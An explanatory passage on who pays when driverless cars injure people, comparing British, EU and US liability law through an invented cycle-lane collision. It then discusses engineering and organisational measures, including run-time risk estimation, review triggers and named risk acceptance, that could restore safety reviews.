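Besides watching the road, a human driver can give an injured person a claim against her employer. If she carelessly injures a cyclist while at work, her employer is vicariously liable and has to pay, even if it chose and trained her well. Few drivers could pay for a serious injury themselves. If a company replaces her with software, the cyclist can lose this claim.

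Burton and colleagues explain this liability gap through English tort law, the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation for a wrong. An employer is vicariously liable only if an employee has committed a tort, such as negligence. Software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort. A company that would be vicariously liable for an employed driver's negligent turn is therefore not vicariously liable when software makes the same turn.

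The cyclist can still sue the company for its own negligence. Employers have a duty to select, train and monitor their staff properly, and Burton and colleagues think courts could recognise a similar duty to choose a suitable system, then maintain, update and monitor it. But he would have to prove that the company breached this duty and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. A company that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault.

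A claimant could also sue the manufacturer. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, the claimant must prove that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The Act probably does not cover software delivered over the internet. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, and a claimant will find it hard to disprove this when the system keeps learning.

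### Tech neutrality and the problem of a negligent machine

Burton and colleagues also worry about how the gap affects a company's incentives. Suppose a company's human drivers injure ten people a year, six of them through negligence, and each injury costs £100,000. The company pays £600,000 for the six negligent injuries. The table compares this with two kinds of software, assuming that nobody is at fault for the software's collisions and that no claim against the manufacturer succeeds.

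| Fleet | People injured | Company pays if it is liable only for fault | Company pays if it is liable for every injury by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| More dangerous software | 12 | £0 | £1,200,000 |
| Safer software | 8 | £0 | £800,000 |

If the company is liable only for fault, it saves £600,000 by replacing its drivers with software that injures more people. Burton and colleagues want tort law to be "tech neutral", meaning that it should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is as risky as the old one. They propose a statute that would treat the system as a person solely to make its user vicariously liable. They think making manufacturers easier to sue would not be enough, because the company that replaced its drivers would still escape liability.

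The main difficulty is deciding what the software must do wrong for someone to be liable. A court cannot ask whether software was careful, so it needs another standard for judging the software's behaviour. The obvious standard is a competent human driver, which works well if a car runs a red light, but less well if the software makes a mistake that no person would make or does a job that no employee ever did, such as recalculating a satellite's path every ten minutes.

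Making the user pay for every injury would avoid the comparison, but it could favour human drivers over safer software. In the last row of the table, the company would pay £200,000 more than it paid for its human drivers, although the software injures fewer people. Burton and colleagues warn against creating claims that an injured person would not have against a human, but they do not say how a court would recognise a machine's negligence. The competent driver seems a workable standard for cars, but somebody would have to write a standard for other systems.

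### A collision in a new cycle lane

The following invented case shows how the law differs from place to place. A taxi company runs driverless cars bought from a carmaker, which supplies their software and maps over the internet. An engineer at the taxi company used to check the city's list of road changes every month and tell the carmaker about any that mattered. In spring, the company ended these checks to save money. In June, the city opened a cycle lane, which was never added to the map. In August, a taxi turned across the lane and hit a cyclist. He broke his shoulder, and his lost earnings and other costs came to £40,000. The software had worked as designed, but it was using an outdated map.

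### Britain

In Britain, the cyclist would probably claim first against the taxi's insurer. Section 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable for the damage if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. He would have to show that the taxi caused the accident, but not that anybody was careless or that the taxi was defective.

With narrow exceptions, an insurer cannot use the terms of its policy to avoid or limit this liability. It can reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2018). If he was riding without lights and bore a quarter of the blame, he would get £30,000. The insurer can then recover what it paid from anyone else who was liable, such as the carmaker. The cyclist does not have to wait for the companies to settle their dispute about the map, which may take years.

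He may even be better off than a cyclist hit by a human driver, because that cyclist still has to prove negligence. In this respect, the Act goes beyond tech neutrality. Burton and colleagues call it an ad hoc solution, because it works alongside compulsory motor insurance and does not help people injured by other kinds of autonomous system.

The Act has covered automated vehicles since April 2021, but only if the vehicle is on a government list and was "driving itself" at the time. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* gives the legal meaning of "driving itself" as no individual controlling the vehicle or needing to monitor it.

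The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will replace the list with an authorisation system. Vehicles will have to pass a self-driving test. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that the test requires, among other things, that nobody needs to control or monitor the vehicle. HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) confirms that insurers will remain directly liable to injured people.

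Much of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. In June 2026, the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marked Part 1, which contains the authorisation system, as prospective. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), most of Part 5, which creates permits for driverless taxi and bus services, took effect in May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it. The government plans to complete the regulations in late 2027, so for now the cyclist's claim depends on the 2018 Act.

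### A safety driver can make the claim harder

Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since 3 September 2026, through a partnership between Uber and the British company Wayve. A licensed safety driver sits at the wheel. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by a firm of solicitors, argues that the driver's presence could take such a taxi outside the 2018 Act. If the driver has to watch the road and intervene, the car arguably needs an individual to monitor it, so it is not legally driving itself.

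This is one firm's reading of the statute, not a court ruling, and the wording leaves it open to dispute. The test is whether the car needs monitoring, not whether someone is monitoring it, so the insurer might still be liable if a company added a safety driver to a car that could manage without one. This argument is weak for an ordinary trial, because the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that trials require a safety driver who is ready to resume control. It may be stronger for the government's separate pilot scheme, in which applicants have to make the case for listing their vehicles as self-driving.

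Suppose the taxi that hit the cyclist had carried a safety driver, and the 2018 Act did not apply. If she had plenty of time to brake but was looking at her phone, the cyclist could prove negligence, and her employer would be vicariously liable. If the taxi turned too suddenly for any driver to stop it, she was not negligent, and the cyclist would have to prove that the taxi company was careless or that the car was defective. Keeping a human reviewer in the car can therefore make an injured person's claim harder, even though the reviewer's presence makes the car no more dangerous.

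The fallback claim may become easier. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes that software and AI systems count as products however they reach the customer. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect where the evidence is exceptionally difficult. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

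### The European Union

In the European Union, liability for road accidents depends in large part on national law. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries it causes even if the keeper was not at fault, so the cyclist might not need to bring any other claim. But all member states share rules on defective products, and those rules are changing.

The new rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. They apply to products that enter the market or come into use after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. A taxi that entered service in 2025 generally stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone in 2028.

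Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many were slow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three had finished and twelve had draft laws when less than four months remained. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An injured person generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company, so the cyclist could have a weaker claim if the government is late.

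If the new rules apply, he has a strong case against the carmaker. Under the Directive, software is a product, and a court has to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The carmaker can send updates to its cars, so they remain within its control after the sale. It cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect arose later if the defect was caused by the lack of an update needed to keep the car safe. An online map that the car depends on would probably fall under the same rule.

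The carmaker could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would fail here, because the city had published the change to the road. Some countries do not allow the defence, and Reed Smith expects Finland to keep excluding it.

The taxi company's decision to end the monthly checks does not reduce what the carmaker owes the cyclist. Under the Directive, the manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable to the injured person even when a third party helped cause the accident, although the cyclist's own fault can reduce his compensation.

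The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If the cyclist presents enough evidence to make his case plausible, the court can order the carmaker to disclose relevant records. If the carmaker refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the cyclist shows that a defect is likely. The carmaker can rebut either presumption.

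However, these rules do not normally apply to the taxi company. It would count as a manufacturer if it had built the cars for its own use, as some robotaxi companies may do, or had substantially modified them. Otherwise, the cyclist can hold it responsible for ending the checks only under national law, which usually requires proving fault.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with this second kind of claim. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* explains that courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a party's fault had caused the harm. The Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on the proposal and approved its withdrawal in July 2025. It published the official notice, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*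 (2025), in October.

Some members of the European Parliament want to bring back the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 debate, Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake, while a leading centre-right member replied that the EU already had enough rules. The member cited the EU AI Act, but that law mainly sets duties for companies and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

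### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of Britain's 2018 Act. The cyclist would probably sue the taxi company for negligence and the carmaker for a defective product, both under the law of the state where the collision happened. In many states, he would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have made the car safer. His experts might propose software that slows the car when the road markings don't match the map. In some states, the court would instead, or also, consider whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

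Such experts are expensive, and a £40,000 injury claim may not justify the cost. But American courts allow extensive discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses before trial. The cyclist might learn a lot about why the taxi company ended its checks.

State laws on who counts as the operator of a driverless car do not fully settle who is liable for a loss. In Florida, the driving system counts as the operator while it is engaged. A 2017 Texas law named the owner of the system as the operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic law. A 2012 California law named the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat was empty, whoever caused the technology to engage.

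These laws help police decide who should get a traffic ticket. They don't settle who pays the cyclist, since software has no money and being responsible for a traffic violation in Texas doesn't automatically make the owner liable for an injury. California also requires manufacturers to show that they can pay at least $5 million in claims. A cyclist still has to win his case, but this requirement protects him from winning against a company that can't pay.

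Congress could replace this patchwork, but by the start of 2026 it had passed no law on who pays when a driverless car injures someone. In 2017, the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have stopped states from setting their own standards for the design and performance of automated vehicles but left injured people free to sue. The Senate never voted on its own version, and no later bill had become law by then. Under existing federal law, meeting every federal safety standard does not by itself protect a carmaker from such lawsuits.

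### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on partly automated driving arose from a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

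McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's estate before the trial. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025) and went to trial in a federal court in Miami. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent (Marquette University Law School, 2025).

In Florida, each party generally pays only its own share of the compensation. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. If these amounts were 33 percent of the total, the jury valued the loss at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating for a loss. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have paid less than the settlement it refused.

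In its post-trial motion, Tesla asked the judge to rule in its favour despite the verdict or, failing that, to order a new trial or change the judgment. It argued that it should not have to pay for what a distracted driver did. According to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla also objected that the jury had heard about unrelated crashes, and argued that a reckless driver's crash did not show that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life. In a decision made public in February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion and found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Insurance Journal expected Tesla to appeal, and an appeal could reduce or overturn the award.

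McGee was still supposed to supervise the car, so the jury had to decide how far a manufacturer should protect other people from a driver who stops watching. It did not decide who is liable when there is no driver, and its verdict does not bind other courts. Still, the division of fault suggests that the manufacturer of a driverless car would lose its most effective defence, because there would be no driver to take 67 percent of the blame. The injured person, however, could no longer argue that the system had encouraged the driver to look away.

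### Can it be negligent to stop reviewing?

The cyclist may want to argue that the taxi company was negligent because it ended the monthly checks. Courts usually decide whether someone took reasonable care by considering how likely the harm was, how serious it could be and what it would have cost to prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. It is negligent to omit a precaution if

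*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose the checks cost £30,000 a year and prevented a collision every two years on average, with an average loss of £100,000. They then saved £50,000 a year, so ending them looks negligent. If they prevented a collision only every five years, they saved £20,000 and the company had a fair reason to stop. Courts rarely calculate this so exactly, and the savings have to be net of any harm that a reviewer's mistakes cause. Still, a company that ended a review without asking what it had prevented would find it hard to defend the decision.

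If a company never repeats a review, its original assessment may still have been reasonable, and the law doesn't expect it to reopen every assumption every month. Negligence is more likely if something should have made the company look again, such as three near misses in other new cycle lanes. Burton and colleagues note that a manufacturer is not negligent if it had no reason to expect a safe product to become dangerous, but that it may have a duty to recall a product that later proves particularly dangerous. As with moral blame, not knowing about a danger doesn't excuse a company that should have known.

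The cyclist has to prove both that the company was careless and that the check would have prevented his injury. In civil cases, he usually has to show that the check would more likely than not have prevented it. If the engineer used to catch 80 percent of dangerous road changes, he can probably show this. If she caught only 40 percent, the check probably would not have prevented his injury, and he may lose even if the company was careless to end it.

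This result is awkward because no group in the experiments on wrong AI advice described above caught even half of the errors. The worse a company's reviewers are, the harder it is to prove that removing them caused any particular injury, even though removing them may cause many injuries in total. A claimant can sometimes overcome this problem with more specific evidence. For example, if the engineer had reported nine of the last ten new cycle lanes, her poor record with other changes would matter much less.

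| What the cyclist has to prove | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The company knew, or should have known, about the danger | The city's list of road changes, near-miss reports, complaints |
| Ending the checks was unreasonable | The order to end them, any analysis behind it, their cost and what they had caught |
| A check would have found the new lane | The engineer's earlier reports on similar changes |
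| The carmaker could have corrected the map in time | Records of how long earlier updates took |
| The missing lane caused the collision | The taxi's sensor recordings, software logs and map version |

Most of this evidence belongs to the companies. Anthony Gold's article also lists records of whether a safety driver intervened, and predicts that a future statute will make companies hand over such information early. Italy already has a similar rule. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts order disclosure of system logs, risk-management documents and information on human oversight. If a party to the case refuses without good reason, the court can treat the claimant's allegations as true.

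Rules like these work better against companies that hide records than against companies that never made any. The presumption in the EU Directive applies when a defendant fails to disclose evidence it has, so a taxi company that decided over the phone to end its checks may have nothing to disclose. Matheson advises medical companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides on remedial action. An injured person would want to know the same things, and a company that cannot say may look careless to a judge even without a formal presumption.

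A company's actions after an accident can also affect its liability. In American federal courts, an injured person generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent or the product defective. This lets a company re-evaluate a decision without the change being treated as an admission of fault. The EU Directive requires courts to consider recalls, among other circumstances, when deciding whether a product was defective. That gives the injured person more evidence, but it could also give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against a recall, even though product-safety law may require one.

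### Compensation without fault, punishment with it

An insurer can pay the cyclist even if nobody did anything wrong, because the payment is meant to cover his loss. Criminal punishment usually requires fault by a person or company, often serious fault. Burton and colleagues point out that most injuries by autonomous systems would not be crimes even if a person had caused them in the same way. Some minor traffic offences need no proof of fault, but a court would not normally imprison someone because a map was out of date.

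The two kinds of liability can therefore fall on different people. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to prevent some prosecutions of this sort. It gives the person in the driving seat of an authorised car a defence against charges over how the car drove itself, but that person has to prove that the defence applies. The defence was not in force when the Act became law, and it would do little for the safety driver of a trial car, who is there because the car needs supervision.

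Companies can also commit crimes by failing to organise their work safely. If the cyclist had died, British prosecutors could have considered a corporate manslaughter charge, but they would have had to prove a gross breach of duty and show that the way senior managers organised the work was a substantial part of that breach. Ending one monthly check would probably not meet this test, though ending it after several warnings might.

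The Italian decree goes further, because it makes some failures to provide human oversight a crime before anyone is hurt. According to Mondaq, a business using a high-risk AI system commits an offence if it intentionally fails to provide the oversight the law requires and so endangers life or safety. A developer can also commit an offence through gross negligence. Companies may be fined, lose licences or be barred from working for public authorities. It is uncertain whether the offence covers driverless cars, since the EU leaves most of their technical requirements to separate vehicle rules. It would not cover lapses in the taxi company's monthly checks if no law required those checks.

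Punitive damages, like those in the Benavides case, go to the injured person, but the jury awards them because of how badly the defendant behaved. By contrast, a British insurer can pay the cyclist without finding out who ended the checks. Unless the insurer tries to recover its money from the taxi company or the carmaker, the civil claim may end without anyone having to explain the decision to end them.

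## What can restore re-evaluation or do its work?

Compensating the injured cyclist does not protect the next one, but several measures could do part of the work that the taxi company's engineer used to do. They act at different times, and most have been used little in driverless vehicles.

| Measure | What it can restore | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software that estimates risk as the system runs | A check before harm | Mostly research; the method described below has run only in simulation |
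| Structured debate about hard cases during design | A check before harm | A proposal |
| Safety case with review triggers | Review over the system's life | Airlines use similar alert levels in maintenance |
| Diagram of who is responsible for what | Review over the system's life, and a person who can answer | Worked examples by its developers |
| Named official who accepts the remaining risk | A person who can answer | Established in the military |
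| Event recorder | Evidence for that answer | Routine in airliners, large ships and new cars |

### Estimating risk on the move

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes software that revises its estimate of a risk as conditions change, much as a driver does when it starts to rain or the windscreen mists up. The software starts from a bow-tie diagram, which engineers use to show how a hazard can develop. Threats are on the left, harmful consequences are on the right, and the "top event", where control is lost, is in the middle. Barriers on the lines connecting them represent measures that can stop the sequence.

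For the simulated car, the threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The top event is that the car approaches one of them too fast. The barrier before this event is the camera-based driving software, which should slow the car down. The barrier after it is a radar-based automatic emergency brake. If both fail, the car crashes.

Engineers normally draw such a diagram once, at design time. ReSonAte recalculates it using three kinds of input: known component failures, the weather, and the output of monitors that check the camera images for blur, blockage and unfamiliar scenes. For a single threat, the expected rate of collisions is

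*R*(collision | *s*) = *R*(threat | *s*) × (1 − *P*₁(*s*)) × (1 − *P*₂(*s*))

Here *s* is the current state of the car and its surroundings, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities that the first and second barriers work in that state. When there are several threats, the software adds their contributions. The next table uses invented figures for a car that meets five threats an hour.

| Conditions | Driving software fails | Emergency brake fails | Expected collisions |
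|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, no faults | 1% | 5% | 1 in 400 hours |
| Radar broken | 1% | 100% | 1 in 20 hours |
| Heavy rain, one camera blocked | 10% | 20% | 1 in 10 hours |

Engineers decide in advance what rate they will accept for each level of severity. If the estimate exceeds that rate, the software can mark the matching claim in the safety case as invalid and start a fallback, such as stopping the car. Engineers still decide what risk is acceptable, but the software keeps checking whether the conditions behind that decision hold.

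The failure probabilities come largely from simulation. If a barrier fails *k* times in *n* encounters under some condition, Hartsell and colleagues estimate its probability of failure as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). They ran 300 simulations to test how well the driving software responded to other vehicles. Even if the software had never failed, the formula would have given a failure probability of 1 in 302. To support an estimate of 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure under each important condition.

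Hartsell and colleagues then compared the estimates with the outcomes of 608 simulated drives. Collisions were more frequent when the estimated risk was higher. The changing estimate also fitted the results much better than a fixed rate, even though the researchers had calculated the fixed rate from those same collisions, which gave it an advantage. Estimates above one collision a minute tended to be too high.

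The simulated car crashed 0.83 times a minute on average, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a car that crashes once in several years. The researchers acknowledge that random simulation rarely produces the unusual combinations of faults and conditions that cause accidents in more refined systems. They report how well the estimates matched the collisions, but not how many collisions the car would have avoided by stopping when the estimate rose. They also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle, but have only preliminary results.

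The risk calculation itself took 0.3 milliseconds. The monitors that supply its inputs took much longer, and increased the time for each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds on a powerful desktop computer. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 0.3 metres in the shorter time and 3 metres in the longer one. Faster hardware would reduce the delay but add to the cost of each car.

Developers may accept that cost because run-time estimation can save money elsewhere. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue that fixed safety methods force engineers to assume the worst case, which makes autonomous systems too expensive to develop. For example, a car that can decelerate at 7 m/s² on a dry road might manage only 1 m/s² on ice. If it had to be able to stop within 14 metres on any surface, it could never drive faster than about 19 km/h. A car that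 can estimate the road's grip can drive at 50 km/h when the road is dry. But it has no margin if it mistakes ice for a wet road, so the estimate has to be right.

### Shared blind spots

An estimator can miss a danger for the same reason as the system it is supposed to check. Suppose the cameras produce a sharp, ordinary-looking picture and the driving software mistakes a crouching person for a plastic bag. The blur and blockage monitors detect nothing wrong. The monitor for unfamiliar scenes might react, but Hartsell and colleagues report its accuracy only for unusually bright images. If it doesn't react, the estimated risk stays low as the car drives towards the person.

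Multiplying the probabilities in the formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently. In clear weather, the formula estimates that the two barriers in the table fail together in 1 in 2,000 encounters. If something the engineers overlooked also defeats both at once in 1 in 1,000 encounters, the true risk is about three times the estimate. Rain affects both cameras and radar too, but it is less of a problem because the software receives rain as an input and can adjust both probabilities.

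The estimate leaves out any hazard that the diagram omits. A bow-tie diagram that ends with a collision would not include the Cruise robotaxi driving off afterwards with a woman trapped underneath. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call it ontological uncertainty when a model omits something relevant and nothing in the model indicates the omission. They conclude that resolving it requires measures outside the system.

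One measure is to add a second channel that works differently from the first. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes surrounding a machine-learning component with supervisors, the last of which could be simple, conventional software that engineers can test thoroughly. It might brake for any solid object in the car's path without trying to classify it. In Tempe, Volvo's factory braking system could have served as a separate check, but Uber had switched it off. The main objection to a simple supervisor is that it may often brake for harmless objects.

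A second channel still helps only with dangers that its designers thought of. The taxi company's engineer caught a different kind of problem because she read the city's list of road changes. A taxi could compare the road markings with its map, but only if someone had realised the map might be out of date. The company can also learn of problems that no engineer anticipated from people who use the streets, if somebody there reads their reports.

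### Debating hard cases during design

Some risk decisions are hard because people disagree about what the system ought to do. Burton and colleagues suggest approaching these with reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People start with their judgements about particular cases, compare them with their general principles and factual beliefs, and revise any of the three until they fit together.

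In one rough proposal, engineers, experienced drivers and possibly lawyers would work through borderline cases, such as whether the system should break the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. None of them should stand to gain from a particular answer. Simulations would help them find cases in which every available action carries a high risk, and replay those cases with different speeds and distances. The cases and their agreed answers would then serve as reference situations for the software's specification.

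Suppose a van blocks a driverless car's lane on a street with a 50 km/h limit. The team first judges that the car should go around it, as most drivers would. The car would spend six seconds in the oncoming lane at 18 km/h and cover 30 metres. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 83 metres in that time, so the road has to be clear for 113 metres. But the sensors reliably detect vehicles only up to 100 metres away. The team's judgement therefore conflicts with its principle that the car should not endanger oncoming drivers.

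The team could fit better sensors, make the car wait, or allow the manoeuvre only on streets with a 30 km/h limit, where 80 metres is enough. They can record the reasons for their choice in the safety case, so that an engineer who later finds that people usually drive at 45 km/h on those streets will know which decision to reconsider.

Burton and colleagues think the method would give manufacturers more control over what their systems do, and therefore a fairer share of responsibility for it. They add that it does not cover events after the design phase, that it needs time limits to keep up with changing systems, and that regulators would ideally supervise it, which would be a big change for most of them. A group can also reach a consistent set of beliefs and still be wrong, especially if its members have similar experience. Adding a cyclist to the group, for example, might improve the result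 more than another month of discussion. The method mainly takes up skilled people's time, and Burton and colleagues do not report a trial.

### Safety cases that reopen themselves

A safety case can become outdated without anyone noticing. Burton and McDermid point out that the system, its surroundings and society's view of tolerable risk can all change after approval. A review trigger is a condition, written into the safety case, under which people must reopen it.

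Suppose engineers assume that a driverless car will have one critical failure per million kilometres, for example a failure to brake for a person in its path. They are not certain of this, so they give the assumption the same weight as one failure in one million kilometres of real experience. After *k* failures in *D* million kilometres on the road, their estimate of the failure rate per million kilometres is

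(1 + *k*) / (1 + *D*)

The engineers set the trigger for reviewing the safety case at two failures per million kilometres. The cars have three critical failures in the next 500,000 km. The estimate rises to 4 failures in 1.5 million km, or 2.7 per million, so the engineers have to do the review.

The road data alone would give a rate of six failures per million km. The estimate is lower because three failures in such a short distance could be bad luck. If the true rate were still one per million, the chance of three or more failures in 500,000 km would be about 1.4 percent. A needless review is therefore unlikely at any one check, but it becomes more likely if the company keeps checking for years.

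The result depends heavily on how much weight the engineers give their original assumption.

| Weight of the original assumption | Estimate after three failures in 500,000 km | Review? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 per million km | Yes |
| 1 failure in 1 million km | 2.7 per million km | Yes |
| 10 failures in 10 million km | 1.2 per million km | No |

A company that is very confident in its design can therefore write a trigger that will hardly ever cause a review. An independent assessor should ask where the weight came from and whether the threshold is low enough.

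A long record can hide a new problem in the same way. Suppose the cars have driven five million kilometres with five failures, as expected, and an update then raises the true rate to six per million kilometres. On average, the estimate would reach the trigger only after another 1.5 million kilometres and nine more failures. If the engineers restarted the count at the update, the estimate would reach the trigger after about 250,000 kilometres. They should therefore restart the count after any major software change.

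Some changes should trigger a review before anything fails. Uber could have required a review of its braking restrictions before it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The taxi company could have required one before it ended the map checks, and another whenever the city opened a new kind of lane. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) describe playground equipment that was once safe but has started to burn children because summers are hotter. They argue that people should accept residual risk only if it is limited, they can justify it, and the assessment remains open to change.

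A trigger for review also needs a consequence if the review stalls. For example, if the reviewers have not reached a decision within two weeks, the fleet could be restricted to 30 km/h until they do. Without such a default, a busy company can open a review and leave it open while the cars keep running as before.

Airlines have long used a related method in maintenance, investigating when components fail unusually often. For driverless cars, the field data that UL 4600 requires could be used to set off similar investigations. Such triggers take staff time and, if they interrupt service, reduce revenue. The main objection is that they respond only to what the company detects and counts. If a car narrowly misses a pedestrian but logs the person as a plastic bag, the near miss isn't counted.

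### Mapping who is responsible for what

A trigger is of little use if nobody is responsible for responding to it. Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to diagram responsibilities and look for gaps. Ryan and colleagues start with the formula "Actor(A) is Responsible for Occurrence(O)". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI-based system, and an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The later version also specifies which of the four senses of responsibility applies.

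The diagrams use a different symbol for each kind of actor and a rectangle for each occurrence. An asterisk marks occurrences that belong to an AI system. A document symbol represents a resource, such as a collision warning or a training database. Arrows show who is responsible for an occurrence, who uses a resource and who is subordinate to whom. Other links show looser associations.

Analysts first draw a diagram of the jobs as planned. They then apply a list of guidewords, a technique borrowed from chemical plants, to ask what would happen if each job were insufficient, missing, late, incorrect, assigned to the wrong person, duplicated, or given to someone who already has too much to do. They draw a second diagram to show what each failure could lead to and how it changes the actors' responsibility. For example, a person who had the job of braking may become answerable for braking late,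 while an AI system with that job can only become a cause of the late braking.

For the taxi company, the first diagram would include the engineer, her monthly report on road changes, and the map that depends on it. When the company ended the checks, the report would have no one to write it. A manager would have to give the job to someone else or explain why nobody needed to do it.

Ryan and colleagues tested their method on the Tempe collision. Their first paper lists eight findings about the accident and treats seven as causes. Four of the causes were Uber's: its weak monitoring of drivers, its risk analysis, the deactivated brake and its safety culture. No court found Uber liable for any of these, because prosecutors did not charge the company and it settled with Herzberg's family out of court. The researchers call the settlement a missed opportunity to test important questions of civil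 liability.

The diagrams show how these failures added to the safety driver's burden. An inadequate risk assessment contributed to poor driving software, which warned the driver late and left less time to brake.

Investigators had already established nearly all of this, so the method mostly organised known facts. Its results also depend on the analyst. The first paper treats Uber's risk analysis as a cause but does not hold the company morally responsible, because staff may have been under too much pressure to act voluntarily. The later paper holds Uber morally responsible despite that pressure. Both readings are reasonable, but a company could choose whichever suited it.

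The method may be more useful before an accident. Ryan and colleagues also applied it to a program they were developing to predict complications of diabetes. Patients from more deprived areas were badly under-represented in the training data, and their records had more gaps. The diagram showed that clinic staff had kept these records to treat patients and had no duty to collect data for training software. The researchers therefore added compensating for the bias to the developer's tasks.

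Drawing the diagrams takes time from safety engineers, software developers, lawyers and people who know the work. Large systems have so many contributors that analysts have to leave most of them out and may omit the one who matters. Ryan and colleagues have had positive feedback from experts, but they say the method still needs a formal study with safety practitioners or a trial on a real safety case.

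### A named person who accepts the risk

An organisation can also require a named official to accept a residual risk in writing. The US Department of Defense does this for weapons and other military systems, and requires more senior officials to approve more serious risks. An engineer who cannot remove a hazard therefore has to explain it to someone who can refuse to accept the risk.

Britain's armed forces adopted a similar arrangement after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are now personally responsible for the risks to life from the aircraft they operate.

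If the taxi company had required its head of safety to sign the order to end the map checks, she would probably have asked what the checks had caught. If she had signed without asking, the cyclist would at least know whose decision to question.

Having an executive sign for each risk mostly takes up senior people's time, though it also adds some delay. The main objection is that the signature can become another formality. An executive who accepts 200 risks a year cannot examine each one, and she may become a liability sink for decisions that her staff made. A company could reduce this danger by limiting how many risks one person accepts, giving her independent advice, and having every acceptance expire after a year or when a review trigger is reached.

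The person who accepts the risk is also rarely the one who bears it. Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a risk is justified depends partly on who is exposed to it, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. A taxi executive who accepts a risk to cyclists has a financial interest in the decision, so a regulator should also have to agree to serious risks. Military practice shows that organisations can run such a system, but not how many accidents the signatures prevent.

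### Recording what happened

People can explain a decision properly only if they know what happened. Airliners and large ships carry recorders for this purpose, and the European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. These typically store a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed and braking. International rules for automated lane-keeping also require a record of when the system was driving and when it asked the driver to take over.

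A driverless taxi would need to record more than this. To explain the cyclist's injury, investigators would want the software and map versions, the estimated risk, the threshold for acting on it, and the original camera images. They would need the images because a log of the software's conclusions would include any mistakes the software made. If a remote agent was involved, investigators would also need the picture she saw and the question she had to answer, so they could tell whether a wrong answer was due to carelessness or a poor view.

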